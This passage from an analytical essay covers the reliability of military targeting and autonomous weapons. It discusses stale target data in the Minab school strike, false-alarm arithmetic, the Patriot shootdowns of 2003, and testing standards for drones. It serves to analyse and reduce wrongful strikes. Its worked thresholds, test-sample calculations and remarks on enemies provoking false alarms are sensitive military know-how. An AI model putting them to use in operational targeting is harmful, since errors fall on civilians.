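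The review also lacked an independent source. Thomas Pickering, the diplomat who presented the US explanation in Beijing, said part of the checking was circular because reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same target information. China's government did not accept the US explanation.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children.

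The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Most of what is known therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and different outlets may have relied on some of the same people.

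With that caution, the accounts agree that old target data played a direct part. The US military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school building had once been part of the base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when the data reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

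Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that databases flagged intelligence about potential targets in Iran as severely out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes despite these warnings, out of what two sources called "expediency".

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which retells an earlier CNN report, explains why nobody had updated the record. Analysts had thousands of targets to update, and they began with moving targets and immediate threats to US forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and some of their records were more than ten years old. The arithmetic above partly supports this order, since a vehicle's position becomes outdated much faster than a building's. But a building's use can change completely while its position stays the same.

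An analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what procedures analysts have for raising such concerns (Kaine, 2026).

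The change was also visible in satellite images found by The New York Times, which showed blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out, reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the military label. Recent images of the Belgrade building gave no clue to its use, but those of the Minab school would probably have corrected the record if someone had used them to check what the building was for.

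AI's role is less clear. The US military relied on the Maven Smart System, which Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes as a data-fusion and decision-support program that helped identify priority targets. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, and the target lists they kept, rather than AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, but its headline overstates the investigation's findings. Officials involved in the Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts.

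凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the September findings, describes the overreliance in more detail. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The March and September accounts are compatible. People kept the wrong label in the database, and some of their colleagues seem to have trusted the software to catch such errors.

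Neither the Belgrade nor the Minab strike used a weapon that chose its own target, so the two cases are weak evidence of how well autonomous weapons recognise targets. They do show the kind of faulty records such a weapon might receive. If the Minab building had been on an autonomous weapon's target list, nothing would have stopped the weapon from striking it unless its designers had made it check for signs of a school. People approved the targets and ordered the strikes in both cases, which is also evidence against the idea that human approval is enough to fix bad data.

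### Letting authority expire

A sensible rule is to end the system's authority to attack when the information behind it becomes too old to rely on. A written grant of authority can apply this rule by stating how long each important fact remains valid and what happens after that.

For the patrol, the commander might require a drone that loses sight of a launcher for more than 5 seconds to identify it again before attacking. A finding that a site is clear could expire after one minute. An analyst might have to check the map of schools and hospitals against new images in the week before take-off. Once any of this information expires, the drones could keep watching and following vehicles, but would need a new observation or a person's approval to attack. The exact time limits are a matter of judgement, and they should be shorter where the facts change quickly or a mistake would be grave.

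A weapon system should also have less authority when it loses a source of information. Devitt imagines a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image classifier, a human operator and outside surveillance. If it loses communications and has only its own camera and software, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw.

People can ignore expiry limits or game them. In Minab, the warnings reportedly worked but commanders overrode them. The repeated revalidation that Kaine describes is harder to spot, because each new approval makes a record look current even if nobody has rechecked the building. Pressure to do this can be intense. The Arms Control Association cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day.

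Overriding a limit is sometimes reasonable. If the drones wait to observe a launcher again, it may escape and later fire missiles that kill people. Users will also learn to work around a limit that is too strict for the mission.

Some of the gaming can be prevented. A record's age should be counted from when the fact was last observed, rather than from when the record was last approved. An expired record should automatically block an attack instead of triggering a warning that a busy officer can dismiss. If overrides are allowed at all, a named officer should have to record the reason for each one.

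None of this would stop someone from entering a false observation date or setting a lifetime of ten years. Catching such entries requires people who have time to compare records with images and who do not report to the commander waiting for targets. Their jobs would also have to be protected from cuts. According to Harici, Central Command had ten specialists in civilian casualties before Hegseth's cuts, and one full-time employee when the war began.

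## Judging detection and false alarms

A drone's software can misread a particular vehicle even when information about the area is good. It can miss a launcher or class something else as one. The first mistake lowers the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the software classes as targets. The second raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets that it classes as targets.

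Suppose tests of the software in the patrol example find a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. About two-thirds of the vehicles the drones attacked would still not be launchers.

### How often an alert is right

The area contains five launchers and 995 other vehicles. Averaged over many such patrols, the software would sort them like this:

| | Classed as a launcher | Classed as something else | Total |
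|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Other vehicles | 9.95 | 985.05 | 995 |
| Total | 14.7 | 985.3 | 1,000 |

Alert precision is the share of the system's alerts that are real targets. Here it is 4.75 ÷ 14.7, or 32 percent.

Alert precision is the share of alerts that are triggered by actual launchers. Neither error rate alone determines it, because the detection rate covers only launchers and the false-alarm rate covers only other vehicles. Precision also depends on how many there are of each. If there are 199 other vehicles for every launcher, a system that detects 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles will produce about two false alarms for every correct alert.

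Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three numbers. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

alert precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For the patrol, *p* is 0.005, so the precision is 0.00475 ÷ (0.00475 + 0.00995), which is again 32 percent.

By the same formula, reducing false alarms can raise precision much more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 33 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent, or one vehicle in 2,000, would leave about half a false alert per patrol and raise precision to about 90 percent. The commander can also raise *p* without changing the software. If intelligence shows that all five launchers are among the 200 vehicles in the wooded corner, the original software would produce 4.75 true alerts and 1.95 false ones there, a precision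 of 71 percent.

A supplier may instead quote "accuracy", the share of all objects that the software classes correctly. The patrol software is 99.0 percent accurate, but a program that never classed anything as a launcher would be 99.5 percent accurate while missing every launcher.

A precision of 32 percent is still useful for searching, because someone who would otherwise have to examine 1,000 vehicles gets a list of about 15 that contains nearly all the launchers.

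### Moving the threshold

Recognition software usually gives each object a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers, but it also lets more lorries through. Suppose the patrol software has three settings:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 4.95 | 49.75 | 9% |
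| Middle | 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

The high threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, but it misses about a quarter of the launchers that the middle threshold finds. Detecting 95 percent of launchers at that false-alarm rate would take better software, a better sensor or a closer look. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the detection rate at the same threshold.

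Real measurements show a similar trade-off. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested seven versions of a popular family of object detectors on thermal images of small drones. The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 percent, and 37 percent of its alerts were false. The version with the lowest share of false alerts, 3 percent, missed 54 percent of the drones. These were different models tested at the same threshold, but the researchers think the first missed fewer drones mainly because it was more permissive, not because it was a better detector.

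### What each mistake costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real target, *W* the cost of attacking the wrong object, and *q* the chance that the object in view is a target. Holding fire has an expected cost of *qM*, and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*W*. Attacking is the less costly choice only if:

*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, *q* must be above 90 percent. If the two are equally bad, it must be above 50 percent, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it must be above 10 percent.

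Under the patrol's nine-to-one ratio, each launcher hit counts as a gain of 1 and each mistaken attack as a harm of 9. With 95 percent detection, the drones gain 4.75. They do harm worth about 90 at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and about 4.5 at 0.05 percent, so the attacks are barely worthwhile even at the lower rate. Objects that only just pass the threshold are less likely to be launchers than the average alert, so an average precision of 90 percent probably includes attacks that fall short of the required 90 percent. The threshold should be high enough that even the weakest alert it allows is at least 90 percent likely to be a launcher.

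This is why a self-defence system and a hunting system should have different thresholds. If a ship's gun fails to fire at an incoming missile, the crew may die within seconds. Over empty sea, an object flying fast and straight at the ship is also very likely to be a missile. Both facts favour a low threshold. In the patrol example, most vehicles are harmless, a wrongful attack may kill a family, and the drones may get another chance at a launcher they miss. A missed launcher could still fire and kill people, so *M* is not small, but the threshold should be much higher than the ship's.

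The formula depends on a ratio that nobody can measure and officials will disagree about, but writing the ratio down at least lets a reviewer challenge it. The formula also can't override the legal duty to verify targets. The calculation above assumes a choice between attacking now and giving up. If a drone can follow the vehicle while a person looks at it, waiting is often better than either.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

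Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles from the ground. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three people.

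The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft's path, as it began its descent, met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

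The British inquiry thought the criteria were far too broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, rather than the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They also had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

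The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is consistent with the British finding that the rules themselves were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered two missiles launched. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook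 a jet for a much faster missile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the F/A-18 shootdown to a false ballistic missile track produced by radar interference. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns. By his account, units had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that the automatic mode could not fire without a further human step. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18.

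If Hawley is right, the false-alarm rate as defined above would not have covered this error, because there was no object for the system to misclassify. A buyer should also ask how many alerts a system produces per hour when nothing is there.

The official US inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, shows how rare the errors were. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

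Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, or 0.005 percent. That is ten times better than the improved false-alarm rate in the patrol example. Yet two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. (These figures count launches, so they leave out any aircraft that the system misclassified without firing.)

The board identified three shortfalls. The electronic identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Its full report is classified.

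Patriot was using a self-defence threshold in the wrong setting. According to Hawley, early studies had already found its automatic mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army came to rely on the mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. The restriction protected aircraft but raised the risk of missing missiles. It went untested because Iraq fired no more of them.

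Friendly fire is still a danger in crowded skies. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, though all six aircrew survived (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026). It is unclear how much software contributed to the two 2026 cases.

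### When a confidence score misleads

The score that recognition software gives an object often looks like a probability. It is well calibrated if 95 percent of the objects that score 0.95 are real targets. A commander might reasonably want to let the drones attack only objects that score above a chosen threshold.

However, a score can be well calibrated in a test and badly wrong on patrol. Suppose engineers calibrated the patrol software on a set of images in which half the vehicles were launchers. Among vehicles that scored 0.95 in that set, launchers outnumbered other vehicles 19 to 1. In the patrol area, other vehicles are 199 times as common as launchers, so the ratio at that score would be 19 launchers to 199 other vehicles. A vehicle scoring 0.95 would then have a 19 ÷ 218, or about 9 percent, chance of being a launcher. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true mix of vehicles,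 but a real commander has only an estimate.

Scores can also fail when the scene is unlike the training data. ARI, a US policy group, warns in an April 2026 paper that a model trained in one environment can produce wrong answers with high confidence in another. A rule that sends low-scoring objects to a person would miss these errors, because the scores are high.

### Errors that every copy shares

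A false-alarm rate is an average, so it can hide clusters of false alarms. An average of 9.95 false alerts per patrol could mean about ten on every patrol, or fifty on one patrol and none on the next four. The uneven pattern is quite plausible. If the software mistakes a common type of crane lorry for a launcher, it will misidentify nearly every one the drones meet, and a town with a construction project may have dozens.

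All the drones run the same software, so replacing one with another would not help. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every weapon of its type, and that many could fail at the same time. A human operator in the loop has a chance to notice the first mistake and stop.

People can share errors too. The Patriot crews had the same training and used the same kind of equipment. Their agreement about the F/A-18 made them more confident, but they were wrong. Agreement from a second drone with the same camera and software also adds little. A limit on the number of attacks restricts the harm even if nobody has foreseen the error. If the limit is six, misreading fifty lorries can't lead to more than six wrongful strikes.

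### Unfamiliar conditions

Error rates measured under one set of conditions can change a lot under another. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list differences in road networks, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle among the causes. For infrared cameras, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) adds weather, altitude and time of day. The war itself also changes the software's input. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that adopts new uniforms.

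The image recognition in the US military's Maven system was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to ARI, and did poorly when the US used it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. Its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

The thermal drone tests by Lenhard and colleagues put numbers on the decline. They trained a detector on one set of images and tried it on others without changing its threshold:

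| Test images | Drones missed | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training images | 54% | 3% |
| A second collection, from a harbour and campus project | 64% | 3% |
| A third collection, filmed from the air and shown in false colour | 99.9% | 98% |

On the second collection, the detector missed more drones but was no less precise, while on the third it was worthless. So unfamiliar conditions don't always cause many false alarms, and it is hard to predict when they will. Even within the original collection, the detector missed 12 percent of drones over water and 68 percent in urban areas. It also repeatedly classed aircraft as drones. The tests scored each video frame separately, so a system that follows an object through many frames would get more chances to find it.

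Military ground targets are also difficult to detect. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on a non-public dataset they had not been trained on, which was filmed in France and Norway and included tanks, armoured vehicles and people. The detectors were scored by average precision, which summarises the trade-off between misses and false alerts across all thresholds and would be 100 percent for a perfect detector. The best scored 29.3 percent overall and 27.1 percent on aerial images.

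The task was easier than the patrol's in one respect, because the detectors only had to label something a "vehicle" or a "person", not tell a launcher from a lorry. But the scoring penalised some harmless errors, such as leaving the gun barrel out of a tank's outline. The low scores are good evidence against fielding unmodified public software, but they are a weak guide to how software would perform after an army had trained it on its own images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

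Adapting a detector to a new place can recover some of the loss. Fang and colleagues, who included US Army researchers, generated artificial aerial images of the new region and trained their detectors on them. This improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent compared with training only on the original region. But false alarms can come from details that nobody thought to include. In tests of landmine detectors, *SULAND v2* (2026) found that background patches with shapes or textures like a mine's set off false detections.

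Error rates for fielded weapons are mostly secret. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* cites older figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The figures don't separate misses from false alarms, and they are too old to describe the current system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since adopted formal evaluation criteria and accredited two AI models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*. The models' error rates do not appear to be public.

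A commander with access to the secret figures would still need to know whether they apply to the area in question. The commander could check by letting the drones search there without authority to attack and having people verify the alerts. If only 16 of the first 50 alerts are launchers, the precision there is about 32 percent, whatever the supplier's tests found. This check would not reveal how many launchers the drones had missed, and confirming a very low error rate would take far more than 50 alerts.

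## Deciding how much testing is enough

In the patrol example, attacks without human approval become worthwhile only when the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05 percent. The commander needs evidence that the system meets that rate, not just the supplier's promise. The amount of evidence needed depends on how rare mistakes have to be and how closely the tests resemble the war.

### Verification, validation and legal review

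Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose the specification for the patrol software requires it to recognise launchers from above in daylight, and it does. The software passes verification, but it fails validation if it can't recognise launchers that the enemy has parked under camouflage nets. The overly broad criteria that led a Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado were also a validation failure.

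Armed forces usually test in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers measure performance and look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. A drone might find every launcher on a test range while its designers watch, but do much worse with a tired crew, a jammed radio link and an opponent using decoys.

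Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States requires reviews under its own policy, and a Department of Defense directive calls for one whenever a military service buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. If the weapon needs senior approval, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

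Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need test results because the law prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target, and whether a weapon meets that standard depends partly on its error rates in a particular setting. The patrol software might be acceptable around a desert base with no civilian traffic but unacceptable in a town. Approving it "for use against missile launchers" would ignore this difference, so the approval should name the settings that the test results cover. The commander must still judge whether each use is lawful.

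### What the directive requires of tests

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever way a service buys it. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within its limits on area and time. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and repeatedly check resistance to cyberattack. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI-based software using new data.

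For weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires the standard of testing to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or enemy interference. A drone allowed only to jam radios would therefore need less evidence than one allowed to destroy vehicles. The directive sets no number of trials, maximum error rate, or minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, though the Pentagon's research chief is responsible for overseeing work on such thresholds.

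Testing continues after the initial operational test. The services must test later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. If an update adds a new operating state, such as a mode for searching without a radio link, testers must examine how the system behaves in that state. A change to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that require new tests, even if the code has not changed.

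### Counting error-free trials

Suppose the patrol software classifies *n* vehicles that are not launchers and makes no mistakes. If its true false-alarm rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

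*f* = 3 ÷ *n*

After the system has assessed 50 vehicles without a mistake, its false-alarm rate could still be about 6 percent, which would mean nearly 60 false alerts per patrol. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent takes about 6,000 error-free encounters with non-targets (3 ÷ 0.0005).

Mistakes during the test raise the number. The last column below gives the chance that good software, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, would pass each version of the test.

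| Mistakes allowed | Non-targets needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Chance that the good software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 93% |

A short test that allows no mistakes would reject this software almost half the time, even though it is five times better than required. A longer test would reject good software less often but costs more. Testers should choose a row before they start. If they plan for 6,000 vehicles, see one mistake and carry on to 9,500, software exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

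Six thousand vehicles is about six patrols' worth of traffic, and a rate of 0.05 percent allows one false alert every two patrols. If the commander will accept only one false alert every ten patrols, the rate has to be below 0.01 percent, and showing that takes 30,000 error-free encounters.

The detection rate needs a separate test. To show that the software finds at least 95 percent of launchers, testers need it to detect about 60 without a miss. This is a much smaller number, but it may be harder to reach, because few armies have 60 of their enemy's launchers to test it on.

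### Why real trials count for less

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but test trials rarely are. Suppose an army gets its 6,000 encounters by filming 60 lorries 100 times each. If the software treats a given lorry the same way every time, the army has effectively run only 60 trials, and the upper bound rises to 5 percent, or about 50 false alerts per patrol.

Repeated trials are usually neither independent nor identical. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of times each lorry appears and *r* is the correlation between results for the same lorry, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical. With 100 appearances and a correlation of only 0.1, the 6,000 encounters are worth about 550 independent ones, and the bound is ten times higher than the target. Testers therefore learn much more from new lorries than from new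 footage of the same ones.

The mix of cases also matters. Suppose the software misreads 4 percent of crane lorries and makes no other mistakes. If crane lorries are 1 percent of the test traffic, the false-alarm rate is 0.04 percent, which is within the limit. In a town where they are 10 percent of the traffic, the rate rises to 0.4 percent, or about four false alerts per patrol.

Testers could measure each kind of case separately, but the number of cases multiplies as conditions are combined. Ten vehicle types, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 120 combinations. At 6,000 error-free encounters for each, testers would need 720,000 encounters, and real conditions vary in many more ways. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call this a "state-space explosion" in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense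 Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. In their view, statistical sampling cannot solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use.

An enemy can also choose which situations the weapon faces, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 offers little reassurance if the enemy has learned to cause a false alarm on demand. Gallego worries that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into harming civilians or allies so that the host country restricts US access to its bases or airspace. Testers who play the enemy can find some of these tricks in advance, but their success rate won't predict how often the weapon will fail in war.

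Sparrow and colleagues think ordinary testing methods are still good enough for machines that apply simple thresholds to a few sensor readings, such as anti-lock brakes. The Harpy, which compares radar signals with a library, is probably more like these machines than software that recognises vehicles in pictures is.

### What simulation and proof can add

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a school bus stopping beside a launcher seconds before impact. But a perfect record in simulation suggests a low error rate only for simulated vehicles. If these lack the mud, rust and odd loads of real lorries, the error rate in the field may be much higher. Testers can partly check for this by recreating real trials in the simulator and seeing whether the software responds the same way.

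Simulation also helps testers find faults. They can vary the light, angle and load until the software misreads a lorry, then explore similar cases. Sparrow and colleagues consider an efficient search like this essential, though perhaps not sufficient. The share of these tests that fail is not the software's error rate, because the testers were looking for failures.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. For example, engineers might prove that the patrol software never orders an attack while its recorded position is outside the permitted area. No number of trials could establish this as firmly. The proof still depends on the recorded position being right, and interference with satellite navigation could make it wrong.

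It is much harder to prove that the software recognises targets correctly, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what every launcher looks like from the air. Better proof software would not supply that definition. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in civilian regulation. Most standards said little about autonomy, and engineers could not yet turn the written rules into specifications that a program could check. It is therefore sensible to prove that the software obeys its limits and to test how well it recognises targets.

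To judge all this evidence together, Sparrow and colleagues recommend an "assurance argument", a written case that a system is dependable, based on tests, simulations and analysis. They point out that armed forces already field explosives this way. Analysts first establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a threshold, typically one in a million or one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take at least 3 million error-free trials. The method probably works less well for autonomous weapons, because engineers understand how explosives fail much better than how image recognition fails.

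### Finding out why a system fails

The IDA method divides a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and choice of action. Testers record what happens inside the system at each stage and compare its "world model" (its stored information about its surroundings) with what was really there. This helps engineers find what to fix, which they cannot do from a count of mistakes.

| Fault | In the patrol example | Possible remedy |
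|---|---|---|
| Flawed perception | The software labels a crane lorry as a launcher | Better training images or another sensor |
| Poor reasoning | A launcher drives behind trees, and the software assumes that the next vehicle to come out is the same one | Better tracking software |
| Bad choice of action | The software correctly places a launcher inside a no-strike area but attacks it anyway | Different priorities or a firmer block on attacks |
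| Incomplete world model | The software has no way to record that people are nearby | New data or a new sensor |

An attack on the wrong lorry looks the same from outside whether the software misidentified the lorry or lost track of a launcher. More training images would not help with a tracking fault, so an engineer who guessed the wrong cause could spend months on the wrong repair.

Testers also have to find out whether a fault can be fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects movement. It should find fast vehicles easily, so if it misses them, the engineers have made a mistake they can correct. With slow vehicles, they can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. A parked vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, so there may be no design that can detect it. In that case, the commander needs another sensor or a narrower mission.

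If developers have only a few pictures of a rare target, such as a launcher, they often reuse them many times in training, and the software may learn details specific to those pictures, like the hangar in the background. Testing the software on held-back data does not reliably expose this, because those data contain the same few launchers.

The method is hard to apply because developers have to fit recording equipment into drones with little spare space or power, and the data inside a machine may look nothing like a person's view of the scene. The 2018 paper also treats much of the necessary equipment as something that still needs research before testers could buy it. Even so, a buyer can ask a supplier to explain each serious failure in these terms, since a supplier who can't explain past failures has little basis for predicting future ones.

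### Testing across the life of a weapon

Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that testing should continue from "cradle to grave". They think a state that prepares for war has an ethical duty to do so in ways that make unjust wars and unjust killing less likely, and that fielding a poorly tested weapon breaches this duty.

Davidovic and Regan's practical argument is that a test result applies only to the use that was tested. The same recognition software might steer a tank in one system and help choose targets in another, so good results in steering would not show that it was ready for targeting. Results can also change with the operators' training. A new environment may require new tests, although Davidovic and Regan admit that it is hard to say when an environment counts as new.

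They recommend fielding the weapon gradually within a clearly defined "operational envelope", the set of conditions in which it may be used. In the patrol example, the drones might spend their first months only searching. They could then attack with a person's approval, and attack without it only if the results were good enough. This partly answers the objection that an army under attack cannot wait years for tests to finish, since soldiers would get a useful system early, though one with less authority.

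Software updates complicate testing because the existing evidence comes from the old version. If engineers retrain the patrol software to stop it misreading crane lorries, it may start misreading fire engines, so the old version's 6,000 error-free encounters no longer prove that the software is reliable. Engineers can run recordings of those encounters through the new version in a few hours, which should catch many new faults. They should keep some recordings secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass. Recordings cannot show how an enemy would respond to the update, so some live testing is still needed.

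Directive 3000.09 calls for software that engineers can reprogram quickly, but it also calls for them to test the changes. These goals can conflict during a war, when a service may want to update its drones every week. A reasonable compromise is to scale the retest to the change. A correction to a map display might need only a short check, while a retrained classifier would need a new measurement of its error rates. Until engineers finish that measurement, the drones could use the old version, or use the new one only for searching.

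A weapon that learns after deployment updates itself, and each drone may do so differently. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such a system learn but not act on what it has learned until people have examined it. Davidovic and Regan cite the concern of researchers Heather Roff and David Danks that the more a weapon adapts to its surroundings, the harder it is for its human teammates to understand its priorities. For a weapon with authority to attack, there is a strong case for switching off learning during missions and treating each batch of learned changes as an update.

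### Better than a person, or good enough?

Testers also need a standard to test against. One option is to require the weapon to do better than a person at the same task, since using people who make more mistakes than the weapon would lead to more wrongful attacks.

The comparison is hard to make because people's results depend on how rested they are and how much time they have. One person checking all 1,000 vehicles during the two-hour patrol would have 7.2 seconds for each and would probably do badly, but the commander could use more people, or ask one person to check only the vehicles that the software flags. A fair comparison would therefore measure the software against the best feasible human arrangement.

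Small differences also take a lot of evidence to detect. Suppose people have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and the software 0.05 percent. Testers would need each to classify about 47,000 non-targets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. If a weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do but carries out five times as many attacks, it will make two and a half times as many mistakes in total.

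The other option is a fixed standard, such as a false-alarm rate below 0.01 percent in the area of use. Officials can derive it from the harm they are willing to accept and write it into a contract. It also prevents a supplier from passing by beating a badly trained crew. But any number is partly arbitrary. Officials may set it too strictly and reject a weapon that would have saved lives, or set it too loosely and approve one that does worse than people.

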